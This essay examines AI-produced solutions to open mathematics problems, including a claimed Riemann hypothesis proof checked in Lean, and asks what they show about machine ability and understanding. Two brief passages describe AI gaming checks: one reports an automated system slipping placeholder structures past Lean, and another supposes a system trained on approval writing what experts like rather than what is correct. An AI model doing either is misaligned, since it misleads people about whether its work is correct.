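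About half of the manuscripts were unverified at release. Within days, OpenAI withdrew three because of a sign error and revised 14 others. These 17 are 2.4% of the total, a lower limit on the share with errors because few people could have read many of the manuscripts in that time. Liu and colleagues ran a checking system called OSVerify on only 11 manuscripts and found mistakes in all of them, but did not count how many of the mistakes would invalidate a result.

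Some of the claims are about questions that number theorists had worked on for decades. Mathematicians study primes through L-functions, which are functions of complex numbers that generalise the zeta function in the Riemann hypothesis. The zeros of an L-function, the inputs where it equals zero, indicate how irregularly the primes are distributed. A Landau–Siegel zero would be a real zero extremely close to 1, and it would badly disrupt the expected distribution. One manuscript contains a proof that no such zeros exist. Another proves the generalised quasi-Riemann hypothesis, which keeps all zeros at least a fixed distance from 1 and so rules out Landau–Siegel zeros too.

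Mathematicians then competed to shorten the Landau–Siegel proof, as Quanta Magazine's *Transformation* recounts. Ben Green of Oxford worked out a version by talking with Astra, and wrote that "no human originality is claimed". Kevin Barreto, the Cambridge undergraduate who had worked on Erdős problems, shortened it to three pages by aiming for more elementary tools. By early November, experts had a version of the argument they could follow. But several had AI models explain or rework it, so how quickly they understood it does not reliably show how close the idea was to what humans could have found on their own.

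Andrew Granville, a number theorist at the University of Montreal, says that he and others spent decades trying to prove the result, so the problem did not stay open for lack of attention. The length of the proof is also unlikely to explain their failure, because someone with the right idea could apparently have written it in a few pages.

### The Riemann hypothesis

The zeta function is the sum

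ζ(s) = 1 + 1/2^s + 1/3^s + 1/4^s + …

when the real part of s is greater than 1, and there is a standard way to extend it to other complex numbers. In 1859 Bernhard Riemann proposed that, apart from the "trivial" zeros at −2, −4, −6 and so on, it equals zero only where the real part of s is 1/2.

The zeros of the Riemann zeta function determine how accurately a simple formula predicts the number of primes. There are 78,498 primes below one million, and the usual estimate, an integral of 1/log x, gives about 78,628, an error of 130. If the Riemann hypothesis is true, the error is at most √x log x/(8π) for all x ≥ 2,657, which is about 550 at one million. Thousands of published results depend on the hypothesis being true.

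Anthropic's models had made a smaller contribution earlier. Staff had asked Claude to attempt the hypothesis, and Anthropic reports that it failed but produced a related new result. Alpöge and a colleague, Ralph Furman, studied that result, and another staff member worked with Claude to formalise it in Lean.

On 20 November Alpöge posted a four-page note saying he believed he and Claude had found a proof of the full Riemann hypothesis. *A Claimed Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (Maier, 2026) gives the fullest account of the note. The work ran from 6 October to 16 November. The argument derives from Stepanov's method, which mathematicians had used to prove a version of the hypothesis for curves over finite fields.

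Stepanov's method bounds the number of solutions of an equation by constructing a polynomial that vanishes several times at each solution. A nonzero polynomial of degree 100 has at most 100 zeros, counting repetitions, so if it vanishes ten times at every solution, there are at most ten solutions. For the original hypothesis, the difficulty is that vanishing several times has no obvious meaning for the whole numbers. Alpöge credits Claude with the decisive idea of imitating repeated vanishing with a long chain of theta lifts. A theta lift is an established way to turn a highly symmetric function for one group of symmetries into one for another.

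Alpöge wrote in the note that "Claude far outpaced me near the finish line", as Mint (2026) reports. He also wrote that he had not yet mastered large parts of the surrounding mathematics. He and Claude drafted a prose version of more than 250,000 pages, which he decided not to publish.

He is also an Anthropic employee praising an Anthropic product, and his announcement came the day after the company's shares began trading. He rejects the cynical reading of the timing. The claim about who had the decisive idea depends on his word, unlike the proof itself.

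### What the Lean community certified

Alpöge released the argument only as Lean code. Volunteers counted about 17 million lines in 175,187 files, with around 819,000 theorems and lemmas and no comments. Reading the code at one line every ten seconds, eight hours a day, would take about 16 years.

On 21 November the communities behind Lean and Mathlib, its shared library of mathematics, declared that they had "full confidence" in the proof. Lean community blog's *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) gives four reasons:

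1. Mathlib already contained a statement of the Riemann hypothesis, which experts in Lean and number theory had carefully examined.
2. Dozens of people compiled the code without errors and obtained the same exported proof.
3. Two independent tools confirmed that the final theorem is exactly Mathlib's statement.
4. Several proof checkers accepted the exported proof.

Independent checkers matter because Lean, like any software, has had bugs. Programmers have written versions of its core in different languages, and these versions are unlikely to share the same bug (Hindustan Times, *Why mathematicians must rely on machines to check new results*). Two checkers, con-leche and con-ron, also come with a formal proof that they cannot accept a false proof.

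The formal statement has passed a further test. Volunteers combined Alpöge's theorem with an existing formal proof that the Riemann hypothesis is equivalent to Robin's inequality, and so obtained the inequality. Robin's inequality involves only the divisors of whole numbers. It holds if, for every n above 5,040, the sum of the divisors of n is less than about 1.781 × n log log n. For n = 10,080, the sum is 39,312 and the limit is about 39,878. A mistake in the formal definition of the zeta function would probably have prevented the volunteers from deriving the inequality.

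Maier reports that on the morning of 22 November, Lean's default core had not finished checking the full export, and the longest stage of the official comparison was still running. Lean's own checker had replayed and accepted every file separately, and no checker had rejected the proof.

The community's certificate covers only the original hypothesis. Alpöge's code contains four more theorems, which extend the result to Dirichlet L-functions. These resemble the zeta function but have coefficients that repeat. One example is

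1 − 1/3^s + 1/5^s − 1/7^s + …,

which helps to compare the primes that leave remainder 1 on division by 4 with those that leave remainder 3. Volunteers ran many of the same checks on these theorems. Mathematicians often use "generalised Riemann hypothesis" for much broader families of L-functions, and the proof does not cover those.

Maier wrote on 23 November that nobody, including Alpöge, could explain the argument from beginning to end. Bloom said that the 250,000 pages surprised him more than the claim. Alpöge expects the argument to become massively simpler and plans to write a proper account.

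### Length and ideas

The claim that every step of these proofs is human-level is informative only if "step" means something larger than a line of inference, such as a lemma or the plan that connects the lemmas. For single lines, the claim is true of any proof, even one by a genius, because Lean breaks every proof into lines that a patient student could check.

Length is the easiest part to establish. No person could check 17 million lines, and the agents that worked on Navier–Stokes wrote more in four days than anyone could read in a lifetime. But Kenneth Appel and Wolfgang Haken's 1976 proof of the four colour theorem, that four colours are enough for any flat map, already relied on a computer to check more cases than a person could. As Liu notes, people had devised the strategy that reduced the theorem to those cases. A proof can also be long because it takes a poor route or is poorly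 written. The Landau–Siegel result now has a three-page proof, and nobody yet knows how many of the 250,000 pages are needed to prove the Riemann hypothesis.

For the forced Navier–Stokes equations, the central idea came from Córdoba and Martínez-Zoroa, and a large number of agents developed it further. This is good evidence of reasoning at scale but weak evidence of an idea that specialists could not have reached, particularly since a mathematician working with commercial models had reached the closely related Euler result a few weeks earlier.

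The Jacobian counterexample and the Landau–Siegel proof are both short, and experts had tried to settle both questions, so length cannot explain why no person had found them. The system could have found the Jacobian counterexample through a well-aimed search, and the missing conversation might show whether it did. The Landau–Siegel proof is harder to attribute to such a search, because no program could have scored a partial proof. It is more likely to have required an idea that specialists lacked, though not necessarily one they were incapable of having.

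The Riemann proof is extremely long and may also contain a new idea, but outsiders have so far confirmed only its length and correctness. If simpler proofs still use the chain of theta lifts, that will support Alpöge's view that the chain was decisive. If the chain proves unnecessary, the important idea is elsewhere in the 819,000 lemmas, and it could be one that a specialist would recognise.

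## Does solving what people could not solve take more than human ability?

People have drawn opposite conclusions from AI's success on long-open problems. Some conclude that the systems have superhuman ability because experts had failed to solve these problems. Others conclude that the systems understand nothing because they relied on a verifier to check their answers, or because their solutions use familiar ingredients.

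### The argument from human failure

In the companion paper on unit distances by Alon and colleagues, Noga Alon writes that the model did "what lots of excellent human researchers tried and failed to do". An argument for superhuman ability can start from facts like this:

1. Experts tried to solve the problem and failed.
2. If experts try and fail, the solution takes more than expert ability.
3. An AI system found the solution.
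4. The system therefore has more than expert ability.

A famous problem may have received less direct effort than its fame suggests. International Business Times' *Anthropic Mathematician Claims Claude Helped Prove Riemann Hypothesis* reports that many experts spent little time on the hypothesis itself because they saw no clear path to a solution. People did spend time on the unit distance problem, but much of their work could not have led to a counterexample. *An incomplete attack on the upper bound of the unit distance problem* (Senger, 2026) describes an attempt, mostly from 2015 to 2021, to show that the upper bound of n^(4/3) is too high. Senger got stuck and released the work only after the disproof revived interest in the problem. Most abandoned attempts probably never become public, so nobody can accurately measure the effort behind a failure.

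Judgements experts made in advance are better evidence because hindsight cannot affect them. In April 2026 Bloom put the unit distance problem on a list of his top ten Erdős problems, partly to rebut the idea that all of Erdős's problems were trivial. About a month later, OpenAI announced a disproof of the conjectured bound. But these judgements were mostly about how hard a proof would be. Erdős wrote that the bound would be "very difficult to prove" if true.

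Concluding from people's failure that they lacked the ability also ignores chance. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 10,000 mathematicians know the unit distance problem and one in 50 of them also knows the theory of towers of fields. That leaves 200 people. If one in 20 of those spends months on the problem, ten are left, and if one in ten of those tries to disprove the conjecture, one is left. That person may still not think of letting the degree of the fields grow. None of these requirements is demanding for a specialist, but possibly nobody meets all of them.

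Unpromising routes also take people a lot of time. If a route has a 1% chance of success and takes a specialist three months to explore, one success takes an average of 100 attempts, or 25 years of work. At the $300 per attempt that Adamczewski and Bloom allowed, a model with the same 1% chance would cost an average of $30,000 per success. Gowers notes that a model has less reason than a person to ration its time, so it can try hard to prove statements that are probably false.

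Such breadth and patience may themselves be more than human, and Bloom describes the model's patience as superhuman. If so, the argument's conclusion holds, but only for breadth and patience. This gives no reason to think that any single idea was beyond an expert.

The argument is stronger for the Landau–Siegel result, because neither neglect nor a bias toward the wrong answer explains why number theorists failed to prove it. They may still have habitually approached it in the same way, as Tao suspects people did with problem 1196.

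### The verifier argument

The sceptics' argument from the verifier is equally short:

1. A program could check every candidate answer.
2. With such a program, a system only has to keep producing candidates until one passes.
3. The result therefore shows search and nothing more.

For several results, no such program guided the work. Experts checked the unit distance proof by reading it, and the Lean versions came later. *Beyond the Library* (2026), which describes a system for translating research papers into Lean, reports a version of 14,831 lines. This version assumes two theorems about towers of fields from earlier work, and the researchers compared those statements with the sources by hand. *Automation Without Understanding* (Park, 2026), an essay in favour of public funding for mathematics, describes another team's failed attempt at a Lean version. Lean's library lacked the number theory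 that the proof needs, and the automated system used placeholder structures instead, which Lean accepted but which proved nothing.

*Mathematical Discovery in the Wild* (Acuaviva and Acuaviva, 2026) reports five results in Banach space theory, which studies spaces of vectors that often have infinitely many dimensions. One result builds on a theorem that every infinite-dimensional space contains an infinite sequence of vectors of length 1 whose distances from one another all exceed 1 by some fixed margin. The open question was whether the vectors in a complex space can be chosen so that this stays true even after any of them are multiplied by complex numbers of absolute value 1. OpenAI's models produced a proof that they can. No program could score partial answers, and the researchers checked the finished proofs by reading them. The researchers also chose which outputs to pursue, so the five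 proofs do not show how often the models succeed.

People can also act as verifiers, but a serious proof takes a person hours or days to check. A search that relies on people can therefore test only dozens of candidates rather than millions, so the candidates have to be good already.

A simple model shows how reliably a system must choose the steps of a proof. Suppose the proof depends on 50 choices, such as which lemma to prove next, and the system makes each one correctly with probability q. If the verifier checks only the finished proof, an attempt succeeds with probability q^50.

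| Chance of making each choice correctly (q) | Chance that all 50 are correct | Average attempts per success |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 8.9 × 10^−16 | 1.1 × 10^15 |
| 0.8 | 0.000014 | 70,000 |
| 0.9 | 0.0052 | 194 |
| 0.95 | 0.077 | 13 |

At q = 0.5, a computer making a million attempts a second would need about 36 years, but at q = 0.9 a few hundred attempts are usually enough. The model overestimates the difficulty, because most theorems have several proofs and a system can notice a mistake and go back.

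A verifier that confirmed each correct choice would make the search easy, since even at q = 0.5, 50 choices would take about 100 tries. Lean cannot do this because it checks whether a step is valid, not whether it is useful. Liu's agents, which use a language model as their verifier, collected many accepted facts that their proofs did not need. In a run of about five days, Danus collected 3,157 accepted facts, of which the main theorem needed 499. Pharos collected 273 while reproving the Hartshorne conjecture, and its final proof used four.

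Comparisons that keep the verifier fixed also count against the argument. With FunSearch's scoring program, random changes to code did much worse than a language model. In Adamczewski and Bloom's trial, only one of the five models that could use Lean solved anything. Pagel (2026) points out in *What does it mean anymore to be a human mathematician?* that people had already confirmed the first 12 trillion cases of the Riemann hypothesis by computer. Confirming more cases would not have proved it.

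Gowers's measure of difficulty by hints can put search and insight on one scale. If experts need k bits of hints and then time t to reconstruct a proof, they could instead try all 2^k possible hint sequences, so he takes the difficulty to be something like

2^k + t.

Ten bits of hints correspond to 1,024 routes, and 30 bits to about a billion. A more surprising hint should count for more bits. "Look for a counterexample" counts as one bit if a proof and a disproof seem equally likely, but about 4.3 bits if experts give a disproof a 5% chance. A system with a verifier can therefore replace some bits of insight with search, but each further bit doubles the amount of search needed.

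"Only search" is a fair description where weak proposals were enough, as they were for many of the constructions that FunSearch and AlphaEvolve found. But a long proof mainly requires a system whose individual choices are usually good, even if they can be choices that a specialist would make.

### The recombination argument

Sceptics also argue that every idea in a system's solution was already in the literature, that combining existing ideas takes no understanding, and that the system therefore showed none.

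Many mathematicians would fail a test of understanding that required unprecedented ingredients, because most published mathematics probably adapts known methods. Alon and colleagues list earlier uses of the towers of fields behind the unit distance counterexample. Lenstra used them to construct error-correcting codes, and Litsyn and Tsfasman used them to pack spheres. Each applied an existing tool to a new problem, which mathematicians regard as an achievement. The model's use was arguably less obvious than theirs, because codes and sphere packings are naturally high-dimensional, whereas the unit distance problem is set in a plane.

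The best reply is that mathematics also advances through new definitions and theories, and AI has supplied few of these. Liu writes that current systems work largely within the "convex hull of known techniques", roughly what one can reach by combining existing methods, but concedes that the phrase is not well defined.

We can judge a solver's understanding better by what it goes on to do with a combination of ideas than by where the ideas came from. In one of Liu's examples, the agent Rethlas had to decide whether all the zeros of certain polynomials are negative real numbers. The polynomials describe matroids, which generalise the idea of independent vectors. Rethlas found a counterexample and stopped. Cheng and Liu turned its construction into a general method and used it to refute a second conjecture, that the polynomials' coefficients rise and then fall. Rethlas had not made this connection,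 though nobody had asked it to look for one.

Pharos achieved more with a suggestion from a person. Shelley and Bosch were working on two problems, one about networks of geodesics and one about a kind of billiards, when Bosch proposed that a single framework might cover both. Within an hour, Pharos wrote a manuscript that unified them, including the definition that makes the framework work.

The original unit distance proof also shows signs of incomplete understanding. It required many primes to split in every field of a tower, and the model used a delicate count to arrange this. Alon and colleagues call the argument "unnecessarily subtle" because existing methods give towers in which infinitely many primes split. Sawin also saw that one prime was enough. A solver who understood the subject better might have taken the shorter route, but human mathematicians' first proofs are often clumsy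 too.

### Knowledge without new connections

A few years earlier, critics could make a stronger complaint. In a 2023 interview with Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel asked why language models had memorised so much of human knowledge without making a single new connection that led to a discovery. He thought even a moderately intelligent person who knew that much would have noticed some. In *On scientific understanding with artificial intelligence* (2022), Krenn, Pollice and colleagues had likewise found no case in which large-scale automated analysis of the literature had produced new scientific understanding.

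In 2026, models linked towers of fields to distances in the plane, ergodic theory to Erdős problem 281, and random walks on divisors to Erdős problem 1196. These results refute the claim that models make no new connections.

A weaker complaint still holds, because in each of these cases a person supplied the problem and the model looked for whatever would solve it. Patel meant the connections that a well-read person notices without looking for them, and the matroid example suggests that models still miss some of those. This may be partly due to how people use them, since an agent that must settle one question and then stop has little chance to notice anything else.

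### What an unexplained result shows

The fact that nobody can explain a system's result does not by itself show whether the system understands it. Some people conclude that it does not, and others that it understands the result better than we do, but both conclusions need a further premise about understanding.

Krenn and colleagues take their account of understanding from the philosophers Henk de Regt and Dennis Dieks. On this account, scientists can understand a phenomenon if they have an intelligible theory of it, meaning one whose characteristic consequences they can recognise without exact calculation. For instance, someone who thinks of a gas as moving particles can tell that heating a sealed container will raise the pressure, because faster particles hit the walls harder. By this standard, Krenn and colleagues classed AlphaFold as an oracle, a system that gives scientists correct predictions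 but does not directly give them new understanding.

They propose two conditions, either of which would be enough to show that a machine has gained scientific understanding:

- It recognises the characteristic consequences of a theory without exact computation and uses them in a new context.
- It transfers its understanding to a human expert.

They also describe a test in which a teacher, human or machine, explains a theory to a human student, and a referee then questions the two separately. If the referee cannot distinguish the quality of the teacher's explanations from that of the student's in various contexts, the teacher understands the theory.

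These conditions are sufficient but not necessary, so a system that fails them might still understand. But Krenn and colleagues also believe that a machine that truly understands something will always be able to explain it. If so, a system that cannot explain a result does not understand it. Their belief is doubtful, because people often understand things they explain badly, and a listener may lack the background to follow.

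Park gives an example of how much depends on the listener's background. Researchers trained a small network on modular arithmetic, which works like the hours on a clock, and then worked out what it had learned. It treated numbers as angles and added them by rotation. On a 12-hour clock, 9 is a turn of 270° and 5 is a turn of 150°. Together they make 420°, which points in the same direction as 60°, or 2 o'clock. The researchers could recognise this method only because they knew Fourier analysis, the mathematics of waves and rotations. Without that knowledge, they might have wrongly concluded that the network had no intelligible method or that its method was too advanced for people.

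The claimed proof of the Riemann hypothesis is equally hard to interpret. Hindustan Times' *Anthropic mathematician claims he and Claude proved Riemann Hypothesis* describes a footnote in which Alpöge admits that he took his description of Claude's parts of the argument from a machine-written summary, and warns that it "might make zero sense". At that point, even the person closest to the work lacked the understanding that the transfer condition requires. It is also unclear who had the main idea. Hindustan Times reports that Alpöge found the chain of transformations and Claude worked out how long it had to be, but Maier reports that Alpöge credits Claude with the chain itself.

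Evidence that Claude understands the proof better than people do would have to come from what Claude can do with the proof afterward. For example, Claude might use the same ideas to settle questions that experts cannot, or correctly predict which variations of the argument will fail.

Mathematicians often use "understanding" for something a community has. In *On proof and progress in mathematics* (1994), William Thurston wrote that mathematicians aim to advance human understanding of mathematics, and that proofs are only one means to it. He thought people wanted to understand why the four colour theorem was true, and that the controversy over its computer proof had little to do with doubts about its truth. Park makes a related distinction between proof as a product and understanding as a capacity that people acquire through years of training. On either view, an unexplained proof leaves the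 community with work to do and does not establish what the system understands.

The remaining work is to digest the AI-assisted solutions. Liu thinks the people who do this contribute more to human understanding than those who obtain the solutions, and far more than those who build the tools.

People can sometimes apply mathematics without knowing why it works, although a mathematician writing in Nautilus claims otherwise. Volunteers derived Robin's inequality from the Riemann hypothesis without following the proof of the hypothesis, and number theorists can now rely on thousands of results that had assumed the hypothesis. But they cannot yet reuse the proof's methods. The mathematician Hector Pasten, cited in International Business Times, said that a correct and understood proof would complete a partial dictionary between branches of mathematics, "something like a Rosetta Stone". Pagel expects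 the Lean code to contain new links of this kind, but nobody knows where they are. By contrast, experts quickly understood the unit distance proof, and its ideas soon helped to refute the sum-product conjecture.

### Will the success carry over to other problems?

AI has solved problems that people had long failed to solve. A problem can stay open for decades because few people work on it, because those who do take the same wrong approach, or because no existing method comes close to solving it. Success on the first two kinds of problem is little evidence that AI can solve the third.

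Pagel used Wikipedia's list, with Claude's help, to count how many famous mathematical problems were solved each year. She found about three a year from 2015 to 2025, none with stated use of AI, and 13 claimed solutions in 2026, all with AI. The increase is too large to dismiss, but the count probably overstates what AI added. Mathematicians might have solved about three problems that year anyway, so some of the 13 may be problems they solved with AI but could have solved without it. The count also omits famous problems that AI failed to solve.

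Forecasts are safest where results are easy to check, as they are for constructions and for proofs that people can readily write in Lean. In July 2025 general-purpose models reached gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad, a competition for school students, and within about a year models were proving new results in areas from Banach spaces to fluid dynamics. There had been good reason to doubt that success at the Olympiad would carry over to research. Liu explains that Olympiad problems come from a fixed syllabus, are guaranteed to have a solution and resemble a large archive of earlier ones. A research problem may have no solution within reach of existing methods, and it is often hard to tell whether a partial result is progress.

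Gowers bet in May 2026 that AI would soon solve many problems that would be hard to dismiss as easier than expected. The Landau–Siegel result is a good candidate for one of them.

Most attempts still fail. Astra solved two of Bloom's 68 conjectures within the budget, and OpenAI's 722 manuscripts came from about 4,000 attempted problems. From these rates, we can predict that AI will solve some of the remaining problems, but not which ones. Checking is also harder in some parts of mathematics. Liu notes that some geometric arguments in low-dimensional topology and symplectic geometry are hard to write down rigorously, and that ability in one area may not transfer to another.

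### When a check takes months

Suppose a laboratory can test 200 candidates a year. If each has a 0.1% chance of being right, the laboratory has an 18% chance of finding a correct one within the year. To raise that to 99%, each candidate would need about a 2.3% chance of being right. Candidates therefore need to be much better when testing is this slow than when a program can score thousands an hour.

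AlphaFold avoided this problem by learning from structures that experimenters had already measured. Progress has been slower where measurements are scarce, as they are for RNA, and OpenFold3 improved in 2026 after training on more structures from drug companies. A method that depends on a large archive of answers is little help with questions that lack one.

Reasoning models might need less data, and OpenAI's can already design new proteins, though they are weak at predicting complete structures. Liu expects the techniques behind mathematical agents to carry over to other long tasks, such as software engineering research, writing faster code for graphics processors, and theoretical physics. Software and processor code can be tested quickly, so success there would be little evidence that the techniques would work in biology. Liu also recommends mathematics as a testing ground because it has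 no physical noise, which is one of the difficulties of laboratory work.

### When nobody agrees on a check

Pagel mentions a candidate quantum theory of gravity that the Stanford physicist Venkatesa Chandrasekaran posted on 25 November 2026, after months of work with Astra. Other physicists can check whether its equations are consistent. But several consistent theories may be possible, and experiments to distinguish between them may not be feasible for a long time. The proposal is therefore not yet evidence that AI can solve this kind of problem.

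A language model could act as the judge, but such judges are unreliable even in mathematics, where correctness is objective. Liu reports a test on answers to the First Proof problems in which a judge was allowed to reject at most 5% of the correct answers. Within that limit, a single language model rejected none of the wrong answers, a vote among 16 samples rejected 35.9%, and OSVerify, which includes a specially trained component, rejected 62.3%. The researchers deliberately used a weak model, so stronger ones should do better. However, in a field without agreed answers, nobody could measure a judge's error rate.

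The best evidence for transfer is that the unit distance model chose which ideas to pursue without an outside judge. That kind of judgement could be useful in fields without a verifier, but the model may have acquired it by training on questions whose answers someone could check. Fields such as philosophy have few such questions, and a system trained there on experts' approval might learn to write what experts like rather than what is correct.

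Some long-standing difficulties are not yet precise questions. The Nautilus article gives the example of compressed sensing, the mathematics behind faster MRI scans, which reconstructs an image from far fewer measurements than people had thought necessary. Someone first had to ask whether this was possible, and the author doubts that current AI would have known to ask. Nobody can test that opinion directly, but the successes of 2026 are little evidence against it, because people had already stated nearly all the problems that AI solved.
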